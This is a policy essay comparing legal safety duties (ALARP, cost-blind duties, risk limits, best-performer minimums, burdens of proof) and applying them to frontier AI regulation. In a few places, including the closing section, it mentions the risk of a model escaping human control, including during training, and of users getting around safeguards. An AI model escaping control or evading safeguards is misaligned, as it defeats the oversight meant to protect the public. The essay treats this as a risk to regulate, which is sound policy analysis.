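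The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group, which had complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk, proposed its own stopping points in a paper. A manufacturer could stop once it had met the harmonised European standard for its type of device. If there was none, it could use another recognised standard or, failing that, criteria based on past data, best medical practice and the state of the art. The Commission never accepted the paper, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino write that certifiers came to treat state-of-the-art safeguards as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible. BONEZONE points out that product standards already required less than that.

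The consultants whom Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote suggested that manufacturers move their reasoning about cost to a separate document. BONEZONE was more demanding, advising manufacturers to remove every mention of ALARP from their files and adding that changing the word was not enough. Their only reason for leaving out a safeguard should be that it would not reduce the risk further, and they should support this with scientific argument or clinical data.

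A company that followed BONEZONE's advice would have complied with the duty. A company that followed the other advice could keep weighing costs where inspectors were less likely to look. Both would have produced similar files, so it is hard to know how much the Commission's position changed what companies did. The position may have led companies to add some safeguards that ALARP would have let them omit, and nothing in this episode shows that devices became less safe.

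The EU later added the benefit-risk limit to the definition. In *14971 and AFAP* (O'Leary, 2023), a reply on a professional forum, a quality engineer calls the 2012 version of the standard "dead and buried" but adds that "inconsistency and confusion still predominate in the EU".

### Strict duties that officials enforced

The Clean Air Act also bars the EPA from considering cost when it sets standards for common pollutants such as ozone, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Whitman*. The EPA still set these standards, and the states acted on them. According to the EPA, combined emissions of these pollutants fell by 78 per cent between 1970 and 2020, while the economy grew to almost four times its size. An EPA study of the Act's first twenty years valued the benefits at about $22 trillion and the costs at about $0.5 trillion. Those totals cover the whole Act, including rules under which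 officials could consider cost, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a strict law must go unenforced.

Giovinazzo (2006), in *Defending Overstatement*, agrees with Dwyer that nobody could carry out the Act as written, but argues that Congress wrote it that way deliberately. Congress expected industry to resist and officials to make excuses, and used absolute language to counter both. That language prevents the EPA from using cost or uncertainty as a reason to do nothing when it decides whether to act. Officials can be practical later, when they work out the details. For instance, the EPA accepted that ozone had no clear safe level but set the standard well above zero.

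This explains the success of the common-pollutant rules better than the failure of section 112, where the EPA could avoid the duty by not listing any pollutants. It had to review its standards for common pollutants every five years. When it tried to avoid setting a standard for lead, environmentalists sued and won in 1976. But enforcement was far from literal. Giovinazzo accepts that the EPA, the states and companies repeatedly missed their deadlines, and tens of millions of Americans still live in areas that fail at least one standard.

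Vinyl chloride is a closer comparison because two agencies regulated it under different duties. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its Kentucky plant had died of a rare liver cancer. By October OSHA had cut the workplace limit from 500 parts per million to 1. The industry had warned of closures and the loss of up to 2.2 million jobs. But according to a 1995 review by the Office of Technology Assessment, plants met the limit at roughly a quarter of the $1 billion cost that OSHA's consultants had predicted.

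The EPA took almost three years to regulate the same gas under section 112. Mendeloff quotes the environmental lawyer David Doniger's explanation that the agency did not want "to either flout the literal meaning" of the law or close the industries involved. The comparison with OSHA is imperfect, because OSHA could point to worker deaths and issue emergency rules. Still, OSHA's law did not require it to balance costs against benefits either, as *Donovan* later established. That law did limit OSHA to what was feasible, so the agency could be strict without having to consider a limit of zero. The lack of a feasibility limit may therefore have delayed the EPA more than the exclusion of cost did.

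Other strict rules also cost less than expected. The economists Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 environmental and workplace rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). The total cost was lower than predicted for 14 rules and higher for only three. Unforeseen new technology explained some of the errors, as it did with cotton dust.

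Their other results are less encouraging for supporters of strict duties. For EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of the cost per unit of reduction were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were often lower than forecast because companies had reduced pollution or exposure less than expected, sometimes by not fully complying. A rule can therefore look cheap partly because companies are not fully complying with it. Regulators also set most of these limits with some idea of what companies can achieve. The studies are a good reason to doubt an industry that predicts its own ruin, but they cannot show what would happen under a duty with no stopping point.

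### Britain's "reasonably practicable" in the EU's court

A European dispute shows that a duty that looks absolute can coexist with ALARP. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", and its preamble states that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. The directive lets countries limit employers' responsibility for unforeseeable or exceptional events, but does not include the phrase "reasonably practicable". Britain kept that phrase in its Health and Safety at Work Act, and the European Commission took Britain to court over it.

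The Commission argued that the directive made employers responsible for all harm to workers' health, apart from those exceptions. Britain replied that ALARP already put a heavy burden of proof on employers, and pointed to its own low accident rate. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording failed to meet the directive's requirements.

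The judges dismissed the case because the Commission had failed to prove it, and they did not rule that every duty worded like the directive allows employers to weigh cost. But by then Britain had been applying ALARP under an apparently absolute European duty for well over a decade, while its factories stayed open and its inspectors kept prosecuting employers. An AI law that required developers to "ensure" safety could end up being enforced in the same way, especially if the national regulators enforcing it already used a cost-balanced test.

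### What carries over to frontier AI

Section 112 did not affect polluters until an agency wrote rules, whereas AFAP applies directly to the company. An AI regulator that wanted to avoid enforcing the duty could therefore do so by never bringing a case, instead of by delaying a listing. A careful developer might still comply, as some device makers presumably did, but a reckless one would notice that nobody was checking. To prevent this, legislators could let outsiders go to court when a regulator does nothing, which environmental groups did under the Clean Air Act. A private group would find it harder to prove a breach by an AI developer, though, because most of the evidence would be inside the company.

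OSHA covers millions of workplaces, and the EPA had dozens of pollutants to assess. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a small team could examine each of them closely. The team would have to compete with those companies for staff, but funding need not be an obstacle. In 1981 Mendeloff estimated that doubling or tripling the standard-setting budgets of OSHA and the EPA's toxic substances programme would cost at most about $100 million.

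Developers' wealth also makes the critics' prediction less likely to hold for ordinary safeguards. The EPA hesitated because it thought a literal standard might close whole industries. A frontier developer can afford the screening, so an official can demand it without putting the company out of business. The prediction is much more plausible for a danger that nobody knows how to control. If the duty required every developer to eliminate the risk that a very capable model would escape human control, an official might well keep studying the problem, as the EPA did.

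Frontier AI also changes faster than the chemicals in these cases did. If assessing a model took a year or two and review took months more, as under section 112, the regulator would still be studying the model after its developer had replaced it. Requiring approval before release would solve that, because the developer could not release the model until the regulator had finished. But it would also shift the political pressure to the approval decision, and officials who feared blame for stopping a popular product might approve it on thin evidence.

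Governments have given way to such pressure before. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, which had caused cancer in rats but was the only low-calorie sweetener Americans had. Congress blocked the ban within the year. People who rely on an AI model at work would probably object even more strongly to losing it, and the developer could add that a Chinese or American rival would take over the market. Officials could use that argument to relax ALARP too, but they would have less reason to, because ALARP lets them demand measures short of closure.

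On this evidence, a cost-blind duty is most likely to work for frontier AI when it applies to safeguards that developers can build and inspectors can test. If the duty doesn't specify when a developer has done enough, the regulator will probably set its own limit or leave the duty unenforced.

### When prohibition is the purpose

So far in this section, stopping the activity has counted as a failure. But Miotti and others think nobody should build certain AI systems until someone can show that they are safe, and for them stopping developers is the purpose of the law. If the danger is extinction, a regulator who stops a project may be doing what the legislature wanted.

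The Delaney Clause shows that a legislature can deliberately choose a ban. The clause was easier to defend when a banned additive had substitutes, since a company that lost one dye could use another. A developer barred from releasing a general-purpose model might have no safer product that did the same work, so the public would lose more and the pressure for an exception would be greater. A narrower ban, such as one on models that can design pathogens, would leave developers with many other products to sell.

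The history of section 112 suggests that a legislature should make this choice openly. The Senate's version of the bill would have prohibited emissions of hazardous pollutants unless the EPA could show that an exception would not endanger health. The final law dropped the express prohibition but did not explicitly allow the EPA to consider cost or feasibility, and that ambiguity held the agency back for years.

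An express ban can stop an activity if legislators still want the ban when the time comes to apply it. Germany's nuclear phase-out, for example, set fixed closure dates, so nobody had to decide whether a general duty of precaution implied a shutdown. A legislature that wants to stop some kinds of frontier AI could similarly specify which capabilities or how much computing power it forbids, and what evidence would lift the ban.

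## Designs that combine the two duties

A legislature can also write a law that ignores the cost of some safeguards and weighs the cost of others. Several existing laws do this, dividing safeguards by how much risk remains, by what the best companies already do, or by naming particular precautions.

### A limit on risk, with ALARP beneath it

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) sets out the approach of Britain's workplace regulator. Above an upper level of risk, the tolerability limit, an activity is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and the company must reduce the risk or stop. Below that limit, the company must reduce the risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Below a second, much lower level, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and inspectors do not usually ask for further reductions. Cost therefore cannot excuse a company from meeting the upper limit, but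 it affects how far below that limit the company must reduce the risk. The same idea is central to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's decisions about nuclear sites.

The upper limit on a person's annual risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The lower level is 1 in a million for both. HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. An industrial site should have at most a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. That figure comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable.

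HSE says these limits "rarely bite", so in most British cases only ALARP matters. In 1999/2000, for example, construction workers had an annual risk of death of about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

The choice of limit could determine whether a frontier model is allowed. The epidemic in the screening example adds about 1 in 800 million to each person's annual risk of death, which is far below the level considered broadly acceptable. The Canvey Island limit, read literally, also allows the model without screening, because the epidemic's probability of 1 in 10,000 is below the limit of 1 in 5,000. But the epidemic would kill 2,000 times as many people as an accident that kills 50. If the permitted probability falls in proportion, it becomes 1 in 10 million, and the epidemic's probability is 500 times that limit even with screening.

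Some regulators are stricter still about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear limit that allows a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of killing 10 people but only a 1 in a billion chance of killing 1,000. The same formula would allow a 1 in 10 trillion chance of killing 100,000. HSE warns that its own figure applies directly only to major industrial sites, so an AI law would need to specify a limit for disasters on this scale.

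### Adequate protection first, then cost

American nuclear law draws a similar line without setting it numerically. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on backfits, which are changes it orders to reactors it has already licensed. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) because it was vague enough to let the NRC weigh cost in every case. The court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when requiring anything beyond that. Under the rewritten rule, which the court upheld in 1989, the NRC can order an extra improvement only if it would substantially increase safety and the benefit justifies the cost.

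Beyond adequate protection, this design is weaker than ALARP, because the regulator bears the burden of proof and cannot require an improvement that costs even slightly more than its benefit. In the screening example, the regulator could require screening at any price if it thought the unscreened model gave the public inadequate protection. If it thought the protection was adequate, it would probably have to let the developer refuse, since screening costs four times its benefit.

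Whether cost counts therefore depends on what the NRC considers adequate, and it can revise that judgment. After the Fukushima disaster, it ordered American reactor operators to prepare portable equipment for a long loss of power. It treated the order as a matter of adequate protection, so it did not have to justify the cost. An AI regulator with the same freedom could respond quickly to a new danger, but it could also call existing protection adequate to avoid a fight with a developer.

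Under the vinyl chloride decision of 1987, the EPA first had to determine a "safe" level on health grounds alone. "Safe" meant that people would find the remaining risk acceptable in the world they live in. The EPA could then set a stricter limit to provide an "ample margin of safety", and could consider cost in deciding how much stricter. In a 1989 rule on benzene, the EPA presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the person most exposed. It then aimed to keep the risk below about 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

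Suppose an AI regulator decided that a 1 in 15,000 annual chance of the epidemic was safe. The developer would have to build the first screening system, which brings the chance down to 1 in 20,000. The regulator would then ask whether a second screen was worth its price as a safety margin. A margin is meant to protect people if the experts have underestimated the danger, which is a serious possibility with frontier AI. But cost counts at this stage, so the public might get a thin margin because a thick one was expensive.

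### Copying the best performers

In 1990 Congress replaced the rule that had produced limits for only seven hazardous air pollutants in two decades. It listed 189 pollutants and told the EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest plants achieved. Existing plants must at least match the average of the best 12 per cent of their type, or of the best five if there are fewer than thirty. New plants must match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA cannot use cost to weaken these minimums, though it considers cost when deciding whether to go beyond them. Within eight years of setting a limit, it must review the remaining risk and decide whether the public needs more protection.

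This order of events would suit frontier AI because the regulator could act before anyone had estimated the chance of a catastrophe. The regulator would only need to measure how well each developer's safeguards worked.

With so few companies, however, the formula for existing plants would achieve little. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and one halves the risk by screening while the others do nothing. The average of the best five would then be the industry average, a reduction of 10 per cent. The rule for new plants would work much better if it applied to every new model, because each would have to halve the risk as the best developer does. Developers replace their models so often that most models in use would soon meet that standard. If even the best developer's safeguards were poor, only the review of remaining risk could reveal it, and that review would have to come much sooner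 than eight years, because by then the model would be long obsolete.

### A factor that rises with the harm

Under ALARP, the disproportion factor already tends to rise with the risk, but neither the courts nor HSE has fixed a scale. A legislature could write one into law, for example with a factor of 3 for accidents that could kill up to ten people, 10 for up to a thousand, 100 for up to a million, and 1,000 for extinction.

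On that invented scale, the developer in the screening example would face a factor of 100, so it would have to build five screens, the last of which costs 64 times its benefit. For extinction risks, cost would hardly matter, though a developer could still leave out a safeguard that was almost useless. For ordinary harms such as fraud, cost would still be weighed against benefit in the usual way.

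A pipeline industry comment published by UKOPA (2025) objected that HSE's factors of 2 to 10 seemed to include an unstated extra aversion to accidents that kill many people. A published scale would at least make that aversion explicit. The estimated benefit already includes the number of deaths, so legislators could then debate whether each death should also count for more in a large disaster than in a small one.

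A steep scale would also give developers an incentive to understate a danger. An epidemic that might kill 900,000 people would have a factor of 100, and the developer would have little reason to ask whether it could kill everyone. A higher factor also does not limit the risk that remains after safeguards.

### A short list of compulsory safeguards

The Factories Act 1961, the law behind the noise case *Baker*, contained both duties. Employers had to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable, but they had to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely whether or not this was reasonably practicable. In *John Summers & Sons v Frost* (1955), which concerned the same fencing duty in an earlier Act, the House of Lords held that an employer had to fence a grinding wheel even if that made the wheel unusable. The duty had accidentally banned a useful machine, but it was so narrow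 that ministers could later correct the mistake with special regulations allowing factories to use grinding wheels, without rewriting the rest of the law.

HSE does something similar within ALARP. It expects companies to adopt authoritative good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates". If good practice is to fit a guard on a machine, the company must fit one even if the machine runs only briefly.

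A frontier AI law could require every developer to have a few named safeguards, such as screening for questions about pathogens and protecting model weights against theft, and apply ALARP to the rest. Developers could then no longer dispute whether they must screen when screening costs four times its benefit, though they could still argue against adding a second or third screen. The law would have to specify how well each safeguard must work, because otherwise a screen that stopped one attack in a hundred would comply. It would also need a quick way to update the list.

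*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a possible starting point. This voluntary guide sets out minimum steps for developers, including deliberately trying to make a model misbehave and recording important risks that nobody can yet measure. Most of these steps are procedures rather than safeguards, but an inspector could check them without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

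### Safeguards A, B and C again

The three invented safeguards against extinction show how much these designs differ. A costs 0.02 times its estimated benefits, B 2.4 times and C 6.1 times. Suppose the model starts with a 2 in a million chance of causing extinction, and any legal limit is 1 in a million. A lowers the chance by 1 in a million, which is enough to meet the limit. B and C are too weak to meet it, even together.

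| Design | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit, then ALARP with a factor of 10 | Must build | Must build | Must build |
| Adequate protection (here 1 in a million), then an ordinary cost-benefit test | Must build | May refuse | May refuse |
| Minimum set by the best developers, who all use only C, then an ordinary cost-benefit test | Must build | May refuse | Must build |
| Compulsory list naming only A, then ALARP with a factor of 3 | Must build | Must build | May refuse |

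Every design requires A. The design that copies the best developers has the oddest result, because it requires C only because those developers already use it, even though C does the least for safety.

The level of the limit matters more than these differences. If the law allowed a risk of only 0.95 in a million, the developer would need B as well as A, and could not refuse B because of its cost under either of the first two designs in the table. If the law allowed only 1 in 10 million, the model's risk would be about nine times the limit even with all three safeguards, and the developer could not release it. ALARP without a limit would allow the release once the developer had built all three.

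### What people have proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a limit on risk mainly to set the capability thresholds in frontier AI companies' policies. A company would first decide how large an increase in, say, the annual chance of a biological attack it would accept. It would then map the steps by which a model could contribute to an attack, and estimate how capable the model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. The company could then mostly test for that capability, which is easier to measure than the risk.

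Existing capability thresholds are not based on such a limit. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, defines a "high" capability as one that would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", without giving a probability. A common limit would let a company treat cyberattacks and pathogens consistently. Fixing the limit in advance would also make it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it had found was acceptable.

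Koessler and colleagues want such limits only to inform decisions, so a company could keep a capability threshold that appeared to breach the limit if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brought substantial benefits. That is sensible advice for a company acting voluntarily, but as a legal rule it would give a developer two easy excuses. Koessler and colleagues also describe the British design but do not propose a number for AI.

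Other industries offer little guidance on where to set the limit. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. What the limit covers also matters. American rocket-launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI companies usually judge each danger separately and seldom add up the risks. A model with ten dangers, each just within its own limit, could carry almost ten times the risk that the limit seems to allow.

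The few figures that people have since suggested for AI are mostly illustrations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case that treats a risk as unacceptable if a model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The paper does not derive the figure, though it lies within the range used elsewhere. Even with screening, the risk from the model in the screening example would be 500 times this limit.

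*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives much looser examples. One is a 10 per cent annual chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Another, which the paper labels fictional, is a 1 per cent annual chance of $500 million in economic damage. For comparison, it cites the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

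Limits for extinction are rarer. In *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing*, a commenter on an online forum accepts a chance of extinction of about 1 in 10,000 for each new GPT model, given the benefits of AI. A hundred such models would together carry a chance of about 1 in 100. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a list of safety standards in other fields, argues that people are far too comfortable with figures like that. American bridges have a target lifetime failure risk of about 1 in 4,300, even though a bridge collapse would not cause extinction. Both views are personal judgements, but the comparison with bridges makes 1 in 10,000 per model hard to defend.

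### Showing which side of the limit a model is on

A limit is useful only if somebody can show whether a model exceeds it. A regulator that relied on operating experience alone would need about 30 million years without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the annual chance was below 1 in 10 million. Aircraft makers face the same problem, so they test each part, measure how often it fails and calculate how failures could combine.

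AI developers can imitate the calculation but not the measurements behind it. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about separate stages of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release of the pathogen. Their example has five stages, so if every estimate were three times too high, or every one three times too low, the final figure would be wrong by a factor of 243. Some errors would normally cancel out, but they might not if all the experts shared an optimistic assumption.

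The calculation also leaves out any disaster that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies this as the main weakness of current methods, because many AI risks are "not only unobserved but unanticipated". It proposes that some people write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while others, working independently and using insurers' methods, estimate how likely and costly each would be. This would probably lengthen the list of dangers, but nobody could know that it was complete.

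Some critics conclude that governments should not use such estimates at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It also argues that governments are unlikely to persuade people who benefit from openly released models to give them up because of a speculative risk. This is a serious objection to a ban based on an official's guess. It is a weaker objection to a law that requires evidence from the developer, because the developer's claim that the risk is tiny is just as controversial, and strangers would bear the consequences if it were wrong.

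### Burdens of proof, margins and substitutes

A law can make poor evidence count against the developer. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe assumes that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan found a similar burden of proof when they compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, where governments commonly set the acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet it.

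Reversing the burden separates weak models from strong ones, though it does not make the risk any easier to measure. The developer of a weak model can use what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, showing by tests that the model could not help anyone build a weapon. The developer of a strong model, one with an expert's knowledge of biology, has to show that its safeguards will hold, which is much harder. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, the weak model might pass, but nobody could prove that the strong one did. The limit would then work as a ban on strong models until methods improved, as Miotti's proposal would.

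Safety margins are a milder answer. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice requires a margin because a model may improve after the company assesses it, tests may understate its abilities, and users may get around its safeguards. Companies often leave the margin out. If a risk estimate could be ten times too low, the developer would need an estimate of no more than a tenth of the limit. But someone has to estimate the possible error. If the risk estimate could be 243 times too low, a limit of 1 in 10 million would require an estimate below 1 in 2.4 billion.

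Regulators could also use proxies for risk that inspectors can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* pairs a warning sign with a required level of protection. In its example, a model that scores 60 per cent on a test of hacking skill must have a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. An inspector could check both the score and the security, but experts would still have to judge whether that level of security keeps the chance below 1 per cent for a model with that score. According to the paper, such links are hard to establish with present methods.

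HSE sometimes regulates a hazard without estimating its probability. If scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer, HSE can assume that the chemical does and impose strict controls. It would also refuse to license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because under certain conditions a rise in that reactor's power makes the power rise further. An AI law could similarly forbid a developer to publish the weights of a model with expert knowledge of pathogens, because the developer could not recall the model or stop users from removing the screening. Such a rule covers only dangers that somebody has already described, but a regulator could enforce it with existing methods.

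### Setting the limit and enforcing it

Koessler and colleagues recommend that regulators set the limit, because people outside the companies bear most of the risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the same for the same reason, and calls for a democratic process. Until regulators act, it recommends that companies publish their own limits after consulting the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

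Governments may not be much stricter than companies, however. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI's promoters have replaced society's tolerance for risk with the logic of an arms race, which favours faster adoption and lower standards. A minister who believed in that race might choose a lax limit too. That would be harder to do quietly under the process used for the Canvey Island figure, in which Parliament discussed the estimates before ministers accepted the risk. But a national parliament represents only some of the people whom an AI disaster could kill. Miotti would give authority over the most dangerous permitted systems to an international institution, or to regulators it had certified.

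When a developer cannot show that it meets the limit, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* would put development on hold until its safeguards are good enough. Barrett and colleagues quote similar voluntary advice from NIST, the American standards agency, that where catastrophic risks are present, work "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Koessler and colleagues describe gentler options, such as further tests, a warning to the company's board, or a requirement to get the regulator's permission. A regulator could also let the developer offer the model only to vetted laboratories while it gathered evidence.

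A government might want to allow exceptions, as HSE does when it accepts that emergency services may briefly take intolerable risks to save lives. A health ministry might ask for a similar exception for a model that could help design a vaccine during an epidemic. Such an exception would need a time limit and an independent decision-maker, because a developer could claim that almost any delay would lead to deaths.

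The regulator also needs the evidence before a model is released, because banning the model is an incomplete solution once people have downloaded it. HSE makes the same point about hazards that are already widespread, such as the asbestos in buildings. Evidence before release may still come too late to prevent loss of control, because a model could escape its developer's control during training, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* points out. The developer would therefore have to show that it was within the limit before it started training, and again as the model became more capable.
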